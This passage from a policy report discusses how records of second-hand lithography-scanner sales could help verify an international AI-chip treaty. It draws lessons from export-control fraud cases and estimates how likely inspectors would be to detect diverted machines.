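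An airline that had bought directly from AOG could search its own records for the company's name, find the parts and remove them. This would have been harder if a distributor had bought the parts first and mixed them with others.

The criminal case took longer. Prosecutors charged Zamora with fraudulent trading in May 2025, and he pleaded guilty that December. In February 2026 Mr Justice Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. Separate proceedings to recover the proceeds of the crime were still under way.

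### Machine tools that stop working when moved

Machine tools cut, drill and grind metal. The most accurate computer-controlled ones can make missile and centrifuge parts as well as car parts, so governments restrict their export. Like lithography machines, they last for decades and have an active second-hand market.

Before exporting a controlled machine, the seller usually obtains an end-user undertaking. In it, the buyer states who will use the machine, where and for what, and promises not to resell or move it without permission. The undertaking does not bind later owners, and neither do the Dutch end-use statements for lithography machines.

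Many Japanese manufacturers therefore add a relocation lock. A sensor detects a move, typically from tilting or vibration, and the control unit then stops the machine from running. The owner has to ask the manufacturer to restart it. DMG Mori, one of the largest manufacturers, warns buyers that it will first check whether the move was legal, and that it may refuse to restart a machine if doing so could break export rules.

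The lock doesn't track the machine, so if an owner ships a locked machine, the manufacturer doesn't find out until someone asks for a restart. But a buyer who wants to use the machine has to ask for one and say where the machine is. The lock also triggers when an owner only moves the machine across the factory floor, which is a nuisance for the owner but keeps the manufacturer's records up to date.

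A capable engineer might be able to defeat the lock, perhaps by replacing the control unit. This would be difficult on a machine whose accuracy depends on software matched to its hardware, but a weapons programme could spend months on it. Older machines without a lock would not require this work.

The best-known diversion happened before these locks existed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Its export application described them as simpler machines that Japan allowed it to sell. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. In 1985 an employee of the trading company involved wrote about the sale to CoCom, the Western body that coordinated export controls. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. The machines were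 already in a Leningrad shipyard when the scandal became public in 1987. Analysts still disagree about how much they helped to make Soviet submarines quieter.

The Toshiba Machine case is a reason to have outsiders audit any manufacturer's count, including ASML's. Toshiba Machine's denial was false, and the officials who heard it had no independent record to check it against. No public evidence suggests that ASML's denial is false.

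Mitutoyo, another Japanese company, makes machines that measure metal parts very accurately. It used software that understated their accuracy so that they seemed to fall below the export limits. In 2001 it sold measuring machines to a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. International inspectors found one of them in Libya after the country gave up the programme in late 2003, and a Tokyo court convicted Mitutoyo and several executives in 2007. The inspectors could trace the machine to Mitutoyo because they had the machine itself, but Mitutoyo's export papers would not have led them to Libya. Understating accuracy in software would also get around a lithography rule based on measured overlay.

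More recent cases involve Russia. In October 2022 American prosecutors announced charges over an attempt to send a jig grinder, a very precise grinding machine made in Connecticut, to Russia through Latvia. Exporting it to Russia required an American licence but exporting it to the EU did not, so the shipment to Latvia looked legal. Latvian authorities stopped it in Riga. In 2024 a Stuttgart court convicted a German businessman of supplying machine tools to a Russian maker of sniper rifles. Prosecutors said he had sold it six machines for about €2 million and used other companies to hide the real customer. They could reconstruct the sales because they could reach the seller, even though they could not reach the machines.

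Used machines disappeared on a much larger scale in Iraq. UN inspectors had kept an inventory of machine tools and other equipment that Iraq could use in a nuclear programme, and they checked it on site. They left just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. In October 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that satellite images showed whole buildings dismantled. Milling machines, turning machines and other precision equipment had gone, and no government had notified the agency of any transfer. The inspectors had good records of what had been there, but not of where most of it went after their visits stopped.

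### What could carry over to used DUV machines

| | EUV machines | Aircraft parts | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | ASML | Each owner, with certificates from approved companies | Manufacturers; governments keep licence files |
| Why owners cooperate | They need ASML's engineers | Airlines can't use parts without valid papers | A locked machine will not run |
| How problems came to light | Undisclosed American claims; no confirmed diversion | A query to the supposed source of a certificate | An informant, inspections, criminal investigations, satellite images |
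| Main weakness | Decommissioned machines; no outside audit | Forged certificates | Old or altered machines; false statements by sellers |

In every confirmed case, someone exposed the fraud by comparing the paperwork with something the forger or seller did not control, such as Safran's own files or a machine in Libya. Used DUV machines would need the same kind of comparison, because a custody record that passed from seller to buyer without anyone checking it would be about as easy to fake as an AOG certificate.

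Checking scanners would be much easier than checking engine parts because far fewer are sold. AOG alone sold about 1,100 parts a month, while between 43 and 87 of ASML's immersion scanners might eventually change hands in a year, so ASML would need to answer one or two queries a week. A buyer would send ASML the serial numbers of the machine and the lens, and it would reply with the last location and configuration it has on record. These records would sometimes be out of date, but a mismatch would still show that somebody had moved or altered the machine without telling ASML.

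It would be harder to give scanner owners the same reason to keep records as aircraft owners have. A turbine disc without papers loses most of its value because airlines can't legally fly with it, but a scanner without papers still prints wafers just as well. ASML could create a similar penalty by refusing to service or relicense machines with gaps in their history. Ordinary buyers would then pay less for an undocumented scanner, so sellers would keep better records. This might also leave cheap scanners for the few buyers who don't need ASML, including a government equipping a hidden fab.

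A relocation lock would suit scanners technically, since engineers already have to recalibrate a scanner after a move. ASML could build one into new machines. For old machines, it would have to design a lock for each control system and install it during a service visit, which excludes the scanners it no longer services and is most likely to lose track of. Owners in China would also have reason to suspect that a foreign company able to lock their machines after a move could lock them for other reasons.

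The most useful method is the one used for EUV machines, which is to start from the number made and account for every one. This could work for immersion scanners even without constant monitoring, provided that inspectors checked enough of them in person and investigated any that were missing. They would have to do this fairly quickly. The AOG fraud ran for four and a half years, and about three years passed between Toshiba Machine's first deliveries and the letter to CoCom. In three years, a small hidden fab making 1.4 million working AI chips a year could make more than four million.

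## Judging whether resale records could support a treaty

Most published designs for an international agreement on AI rely on counting AI chips and the data centres that hold them. They give much less coverage to the machines that make the chips, and almost none to second-hand sales of those machines.

### How existing proposals treat chipmaking equipment

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts methods from nuclear inspections to a hypothetical agreement on AI chips. Governments would declare their chips and chipmaking machines, giving the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each. Inspectors would search known fabs for undeclared machines and monitor equipment suppliers' sales for signs of secret fabs. Cameras would record the machines in transit, and inspectors would watch their destruction. Baker presents this as evidence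 that verification is possible, not as a recommended policy. He lists no separate measures for used machines.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could count a fab's lithography machines to work out the most chips it could make. This works only at fabs that inspectors know about. Governments could use satellite images, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers to find the others.

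Other proposals mention lithography mainly as an example. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that an international body and intelligence agencies track the main inputs to chipmaking, including EUV machines. They judged this moderately feasible within one to three years but left the details to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also gives EUV machines as its example of equipment to restrict.

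Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) went further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposing an international register of critical equipment, with tamper-resistant transfer records, electronic tags, and penalties for owners whose inventories don't match. Their list of examples includes EUV machines, Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers, but not DUV machines. DUV machines also contain Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers, so a register based on this list might track the lens of a used immersion scanner but not the scanner itself.

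*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with the closest thing to a rule on resale. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft forbids any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips unless the treaty's technical body has authorised it and tracks it. It doesn't distinguish new machines from used ones, so it would cover resales.

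The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, but sales of equipment would need the consensus of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that chips become obsolete within a few years, while equipment can keep producing chips for much longer. A country could join the agreement, build up its factories and then withdraw.

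Two clauses in the draft treaty could let used scanners escape its controls. The first lets members freely trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but the draft leaves some of the key definitions to an annex, so an immersion scanner that has spent ten years making sensor chips might or might not qualify. The second ends the monitoring of a fab once the technical body has satisfactorily overseen its closure or conversion. That is when the fab's machines go to dealers, so the closure procedure would have to account for each of them.

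*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals. Seven include a register of where chips are, but only two include export controls on fab equipment. None of the survey's categories covers the resale of equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten see little urgency. They argue that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and that it will probably remain so for some years. Covert fabs would become practical once smaller amounts of computing power were dangerous, but by then hidden data centres would be the harder problem, because they are smaller still. This argument is fair for the best chips, which need EUV machines, but weaker for 7 nm chips, because two to four immersion scanners could support a fab making more than a million working AI chips a year. Such a fab would still need high-bandwidth memory, which only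 three companies make, but it could keep supplying new data centres after inspectors had found the first one.

### A procedure for each change of hands

A treaty would need a body that checks compliance, called a verifier, and rules for what owners must report to it. The table gives a lighter and a stricter version of each rule.

| Step | Lighter version | Stricter version | Main objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
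| Opening declaration | Owners list their machines | Owners and makers file separate lists, and inspectors count | Chipmakers; governments with large fleets |
| Notice before de-installation | Report 30 days ahead | Wait for permission | Sellers in a hurry |
| Licensed brokers | Keep and file records | Send every sale through the original maker | Brokers; competition authorities |
| Confirmation of arrival | Buyer's signed statement | Inspector's visit | Buyers; host governments |
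| Proof of scrapping | Photographs and serial numbers | Witnessed destruction of the main modules | Parts dealers; owners of old machines |
| Lost history | Register without penalty | Confiscate the machine | Honest owners, or governments that want to punish past smuggling |

The opening declaration matters most, because later records can account only for machines listed in it. Each owner would give the model, serial number, lens number and address of every immersion machine, including any in crates. ASML and Nikon would separately list every machine they had built and its last known owner. Inspectors would start by looking for machines that a maker had listed but no owner had declared.

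Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to register their large clusters of AI chips and would require updates every 90 days. That schedule should also work for scanners, which are far fewer and seldom move. Chipmakers would object that a register of scanners revealed their production capacity. China might object more strongly, because much of the information used to check its declaration would come from a Dutch company.

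Inspectors would then have to confirm that the machines were where the owners said. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to check at random, which for one round of checks is

$$\text{items to check} = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

Here p is the desired chance of detecting a violation, M is the number of items involved in it and N is the total. If 4 of ASML's 1,300 immersion scanners were missing, inspectors would need 747 checks for a 90% chance of noticing. The formula allows for checking the same machine twice. Without repeats, about 570 checks would be enough, but that is still 44% of the fleet. Random sampling saves much more work with AI chips, because a serious violation would involve thousands of them. For scanners, it would be simpler to count every one each year, at about 25 a week, and use sampling for slower checks such as reading lens numbers.

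A machine's owner would notify the verifier before moving it. Scher and colleagues propose 14 days' notice for AI chips, but a scanner's owner could easily give 30, because dismantling a scanner already takes planning. Inspectors would use the time to photograph the type plate, read the lens number and prepare numbered seals for the crates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts such seals on nuclear material, and its inspectors check them for tampering.

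Requiring permission as well as notice would be more contentious. Under a consensus rule, the United States and China could each block any sale, including one between two Chinese makers of sensor chips. The council might also have to vote once or twice a week. A better rule would let a sale go ahead unless a council member objected within the notice period and gave a reason. Liquidators who need to clear a building would still dislike the delay. The draft treaty lets owners of chips report emergency moves afterwards. That exception would work for machines in a flooded fab, but bankruptcy should not count as an emergency.

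A licensed broker would file the names of each machine's supplier and buyer with the verifier. The broker could still buy machines for stock, but its warehouse would become a declared site that inspectors could visit. Brokers would accept this only if the verifier kept the names secret. Sending every sale through the original maker would produce better records, but it would also give ASML control over dealers who compete with its own refurbished machines. Competition authorities would probably object to that.

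Each sale would stay open in the verifier's records until somebody confirmed that the machine had arrived. Wasil and colleagues point to an American precedent, the Blue Lantern programme, which checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A buyer's signed statement is easy to get but worth little if the buyer is cheating. A report from the engineers who install the machine would be better, although Chinese fabs might stop admitting ASML's engineers if they knew the engineers reported to a verifier. With only one or two arrivals a week, the verifier could send an inspector to each.

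If nobody confirmed an arrival within, say, 90 days, the last confirmed holder would have to explain where the machine was. The holder's government would also have to report the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using such duties to assign blame, because a government that could reasonably have spotted a violation on its territory but didn't report it may have been involved.

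The draft treaty's rule on chips is a good starting point for scrapped machines. It counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it prohibits reselling salvaged parts without authorisation. A scanner that no longer works should likewise stay in the records until its owner has accounted for its main modules. But a general ban on selling salvaged parts would stop many legitimate repairs, so the verifier should allow sales of lenses, stages and lasers that it has registered.

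Baker mentions that chips could be handled more cheaply by storing them until they are obsolete and then destroying them without close supervision. This would not work for immersion scanners, because a 15-year-old machine can still print fine patterns.

Some owners will be unable to document their machines' earlier history, perhaps because they bought them from a bankrupt company. Punishing these owners would lead them to hide the machines, but always forgiving them would let anybody launder a diverted machine by claiming to have lost the papers. A reasonable compromise would be a single registration period of about a year. Inspectors would record each machine's modules, compare them with the makers' lists of missing machines, and give the machine a new entry. After that period, they would treat any unregistered machine as diverted until its owner proved otherwise.

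Registering smuggled scanners would require a legal exemption, because an owner who registered one might incriminate itself under American export rules. Governments that had spent years trying to stop such smuggling would be reluctant to grant the exemption, but without it the machines they most wanted to find would probably stay hidden.

### A yearly balance

With these reports, the verifier could draw up a balance for each site and each country every year:

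$$\text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{scrapped} = \text{closing stock}$$

The IAEA keeps similar accounts of nuclear material and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), combines them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Scanners are easier to count than nuclear material because they are whole machines, while small amounts of nuclear material can be lost in pipes.

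Suppose a country starts the year with 300 immersion scanners. All the figures below are invented.

| | Fab A | Dealer's warehouse | All other sites | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60 | 4 | 236 | 300 |
| New machines delivered | +8 | 0 | +32 | +40 |
| Used machines imported | 0 | +6 | +4 | +10 |
| Bought within the country | 0 | +5 | +7 | +12 |
| Sold within the country | −5 | −7 | 0 | −12 |
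| Exported | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Scrapped | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Expected closing stock | 62 | 6 | 276 | 344 |
| Inspectors' count | 62 | 4 | 276 | 342 |
| Missing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The national column shows only that two machines out of 344 are missing, while the site columns show that the dealer had them last. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a lorry in transit on 31 December. But two scanners could be enough for a small hidden fab, so inspectors should find out within days what happened to them.

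The closing figures have to come from inspectors' own counts, because a dealer that supplied its own figure could write "6" and the balance would close. A more careful dealer might report selling the two scanners to a newly registered company, which would declare them as crated in storage. The balance would then close even if inspectors counted the crates accurately, until somebody opened one. Inspectors should therefore open any crate that has been in storage for a long time if no independent observer saw the machine being packed, even if the seals are intact.

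### How likely a diversion is to show up

Suppose that each diverted scanner has a 50% chance of leaving a visible discrepancy, such as a missing arrival report. If a government diverts four and the chances are independent, the chance that all four go unseen is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

or about 6%. For a fab that needed only two scanners, it would be 25%.

The chances are probably not independent, though. A government that had found one cooperative broker would probably use the same broker, forwarding agent and style of forged invoice for all four machines. If the forgeries were good enough to hide the first machine, they would probably hide the rest. In the extreme case, either all four leave a discrepancy or none does, so the chance of missing everything is 50%.

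A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose half the possible routes are quiet, with a 10% chance of detection for each machine, and half are risky, with a 90% chance. The average is still 50%. If all four scanners take the same route and the government can't tell in advance which kind it is, the chance that nobody notices any of them is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.33$$

If its first scanner arrived without trouble, the government could be 90% confident that it had found a route likely to escape notice, and it could send the others the same way.

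| Assumption about four diverted scanners | Chance that all go unseen |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 50% chance of detection | 6% |
| One shared route, equally likely to be quiet or risky | 33% |
| One shared route, where all show up or none does | 50% |
| A route already known to be quiet | 66% |

The last row is probably the best guide to what a determined government would do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that a rational cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. An average detection rate across all lawful-looking sales would therefore make the system look stronger than it is.

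More paperwork from the same people would not help much, because each check needs to rely on a different source. If ASML's service files, an inspector's visit and a bank's payment records each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a route used to divert several machines, the chance of all three missing it would be about 13%. Finding one machine diverted through a shared route may also lead inspectors to the others, as one forged certificate led airlines to AOG Technics' other parts.

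Mistakes in lawful sales cause the opposite problem. If 200 lawful sales take place in a year and 5% of the reports contain a clerical error, the verifier gets

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10\ \text{false alarms}$$

Some discrepancies would be clerical errors. A clerk might copy a dealer's stock number instead of the maker's serial number. If there were four diversions in a year, each with a 50% chance of detection, inspectors would see 12 discrepancies on average, ten from errors and two from diversions. They could not tell from the total that anything was wrong, because errors alone would produce 12 or more discrepancies in about 30% of years.

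Inspectors would therefore have to resolve each alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and partial penalties. A phone call and a photograph of the type plate would resolve most clerical errors at the first stage. A check digit in each registration number, like those used for shipping containers, would catch many typing mistakes before anyone filed them.

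Two hundred sales is the lower estimate for ASML's whole fleet. Tracking only immersion scanners would reduce sales to between 43 and 87, and false alarms to between two and four. But a government could raise the number of false alarms again by encouraging its companies to keep careless records. With a 20% error rate, 87 sales would produce about 17 false alarms, and two real ones would be easy to miss among them. The treaty should therefore treat a persistently high error rate as a reason for more inspections, whether or not anyone can prove bad intent.

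### Objections and replies

The most serious difficulty is machines that their makers lost track of before the agreement. A yearly balance can be consistent and still omit a scanner that was missing from the opening stock. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. The IAEA's older system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and Baker records that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

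The best response is to compare the declarations with the number of scanners ever made, and to treat every scanner they don't account for as a lead. Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the searching. According to Baker, the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and in three of them it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The verifier would also need the right to inspect a suspected site at short notice. Even then, some old scanners might never be found.

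Negotiations could make this worse, because a government that expected a treaty would have a reason to hide scanners before it took effect. Backdating the declaration would help. If owners had to account for every immersion scanner they had held since, say, January 2026, they would have to name the buyer of any they sold during the negotiations. Governments could also start a voluntary register before they agreed on anything else. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

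States outside the agreement could buy and sell scanners among themselves without telling anyone. Under the draft treaty, members would refuse by default to sell them equipment, but this would not affect machines already there. Members could pressure these states by supplying parts and maintenance only for registered scanners. This would work better on a commercial chipmaker than on a secret fab with its own engineers and a stock of parts.

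Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because it has TSMC's fabs but might not be able to sign a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could bring TSMC's surplus scanners into the register.

Companies would object that the register would expose commercial secrets. The number and type of scanners in a fab reveal roughly how much it can produce, and visiting inspectors might see more. However, governments have disclosed more sensitive information. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The verifier also needs much less information than a competitor would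 want. It has to know where each scanner is, but not what it prints, how it is adjusted or what it cost. Fabs could cover other equipment during visits, and the verifier could publish only national totals.

Papers could still be forged at every step. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on AI chips would not withstand a determined adversary, and a scanner's type plate could be forged too. A scanner is easier to identify than a chip, though, because it contains several numbered modules and a lens with its own pattern of optical errors.

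Comparing documents from different sources can also expose a lie. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents described it as intended for acid filtration. In the same way, a scanner that a dealer described as scrap might appear on a freight company's papers as fragile optical equipment.

This works less well when a government controls all the sources. Inside its own country, it could supply a false buyer, a false customs record and a false fab manager who confirmed the delivery. Inspectors would then have to rely on foreign makers' records, their own visits and people willing to talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and cite an American programme that gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties in financial cases. A reward like that might persuade a broker's employee, but a worker in a secret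 state fab would risk much more by talking.

### New machines made in China

Resale records cannot reveal a machine that has never been resold. A government with its own supplier could send new immersion scanners straight from the factory to a hidden fab, and no foreign seller, broker or customs office would have a record of them.

China is close to having such a supplier in Shanghai Aishengna. The company had reportedly begun production by July 2026 and planned to make about five machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027, but the evidence that production has begun comes from one unnamed source. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* names SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the expected buyers.

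The source told Potkin that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng, and the two share an address in Shanghai, according to company records. They may be parts of one programme, so Yuliangsheng's earlier target of 12 machines by the end of 2026 should probably not be added to Aishengna's five.

The machines still needed testing, and the first ones were for production-line trials rather than large-scale output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that no speed or overlay figures were public and that the Financial Times had compared Yuliangsheng's design with ASML's NXT:1950i. If they matched the NXT:1950i's speed, the 25 planned machines could equip about four to eight small hidden fabs, or fewer if they broke down often.

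Sterling notes that Chinese chipmakers may accept a weaker domestic machine if the United States could later block the sale or servicing of a foreign one. According to Tom's Hardware, China has also required chipmakers since the end of 2025 to buy at least half the equipment for new fab capacity from domestic suppliers, so Aishengna should have customers while it improves.

Under a treaty that included China, inspectors could count these machines as they left the factory. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It allowed inspections of former missile factories for 13 years, and inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Aishengna plans to make fewer than two machines a month in 2027, so inspectors at the gate could record every one. But they would need to know about every factory, and China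 would have to admit them to one of its most sensitive industrial projects.

Inspectors could partly check declared output against shipments of foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many of the critical components come from Japan and that delays there have held output to about five machines this year. If Japanese suppliers had shipped enough of a component for 30 machines and Aishengna had declared 20, inspectors could ask about the other ten. The extra components might be spares, however, and the check would become less useful as Chinese companies learned to make the parts themselves.

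Resale records would still be useful while most of China's immersion scanners came from ASML. If SMIC installed Aishengna's machines in a declared fab and moved its old ASML scanners to a hidden one, for instance, the yearly balance would show the ASML scanners missing. But a government that knew this could leave the ASML scanners in place and send the Chinese ones to the hidden fab. Its chance of getting caught would then depend on the count of scanners leaving Aishengna's factory, however good the resale records were.
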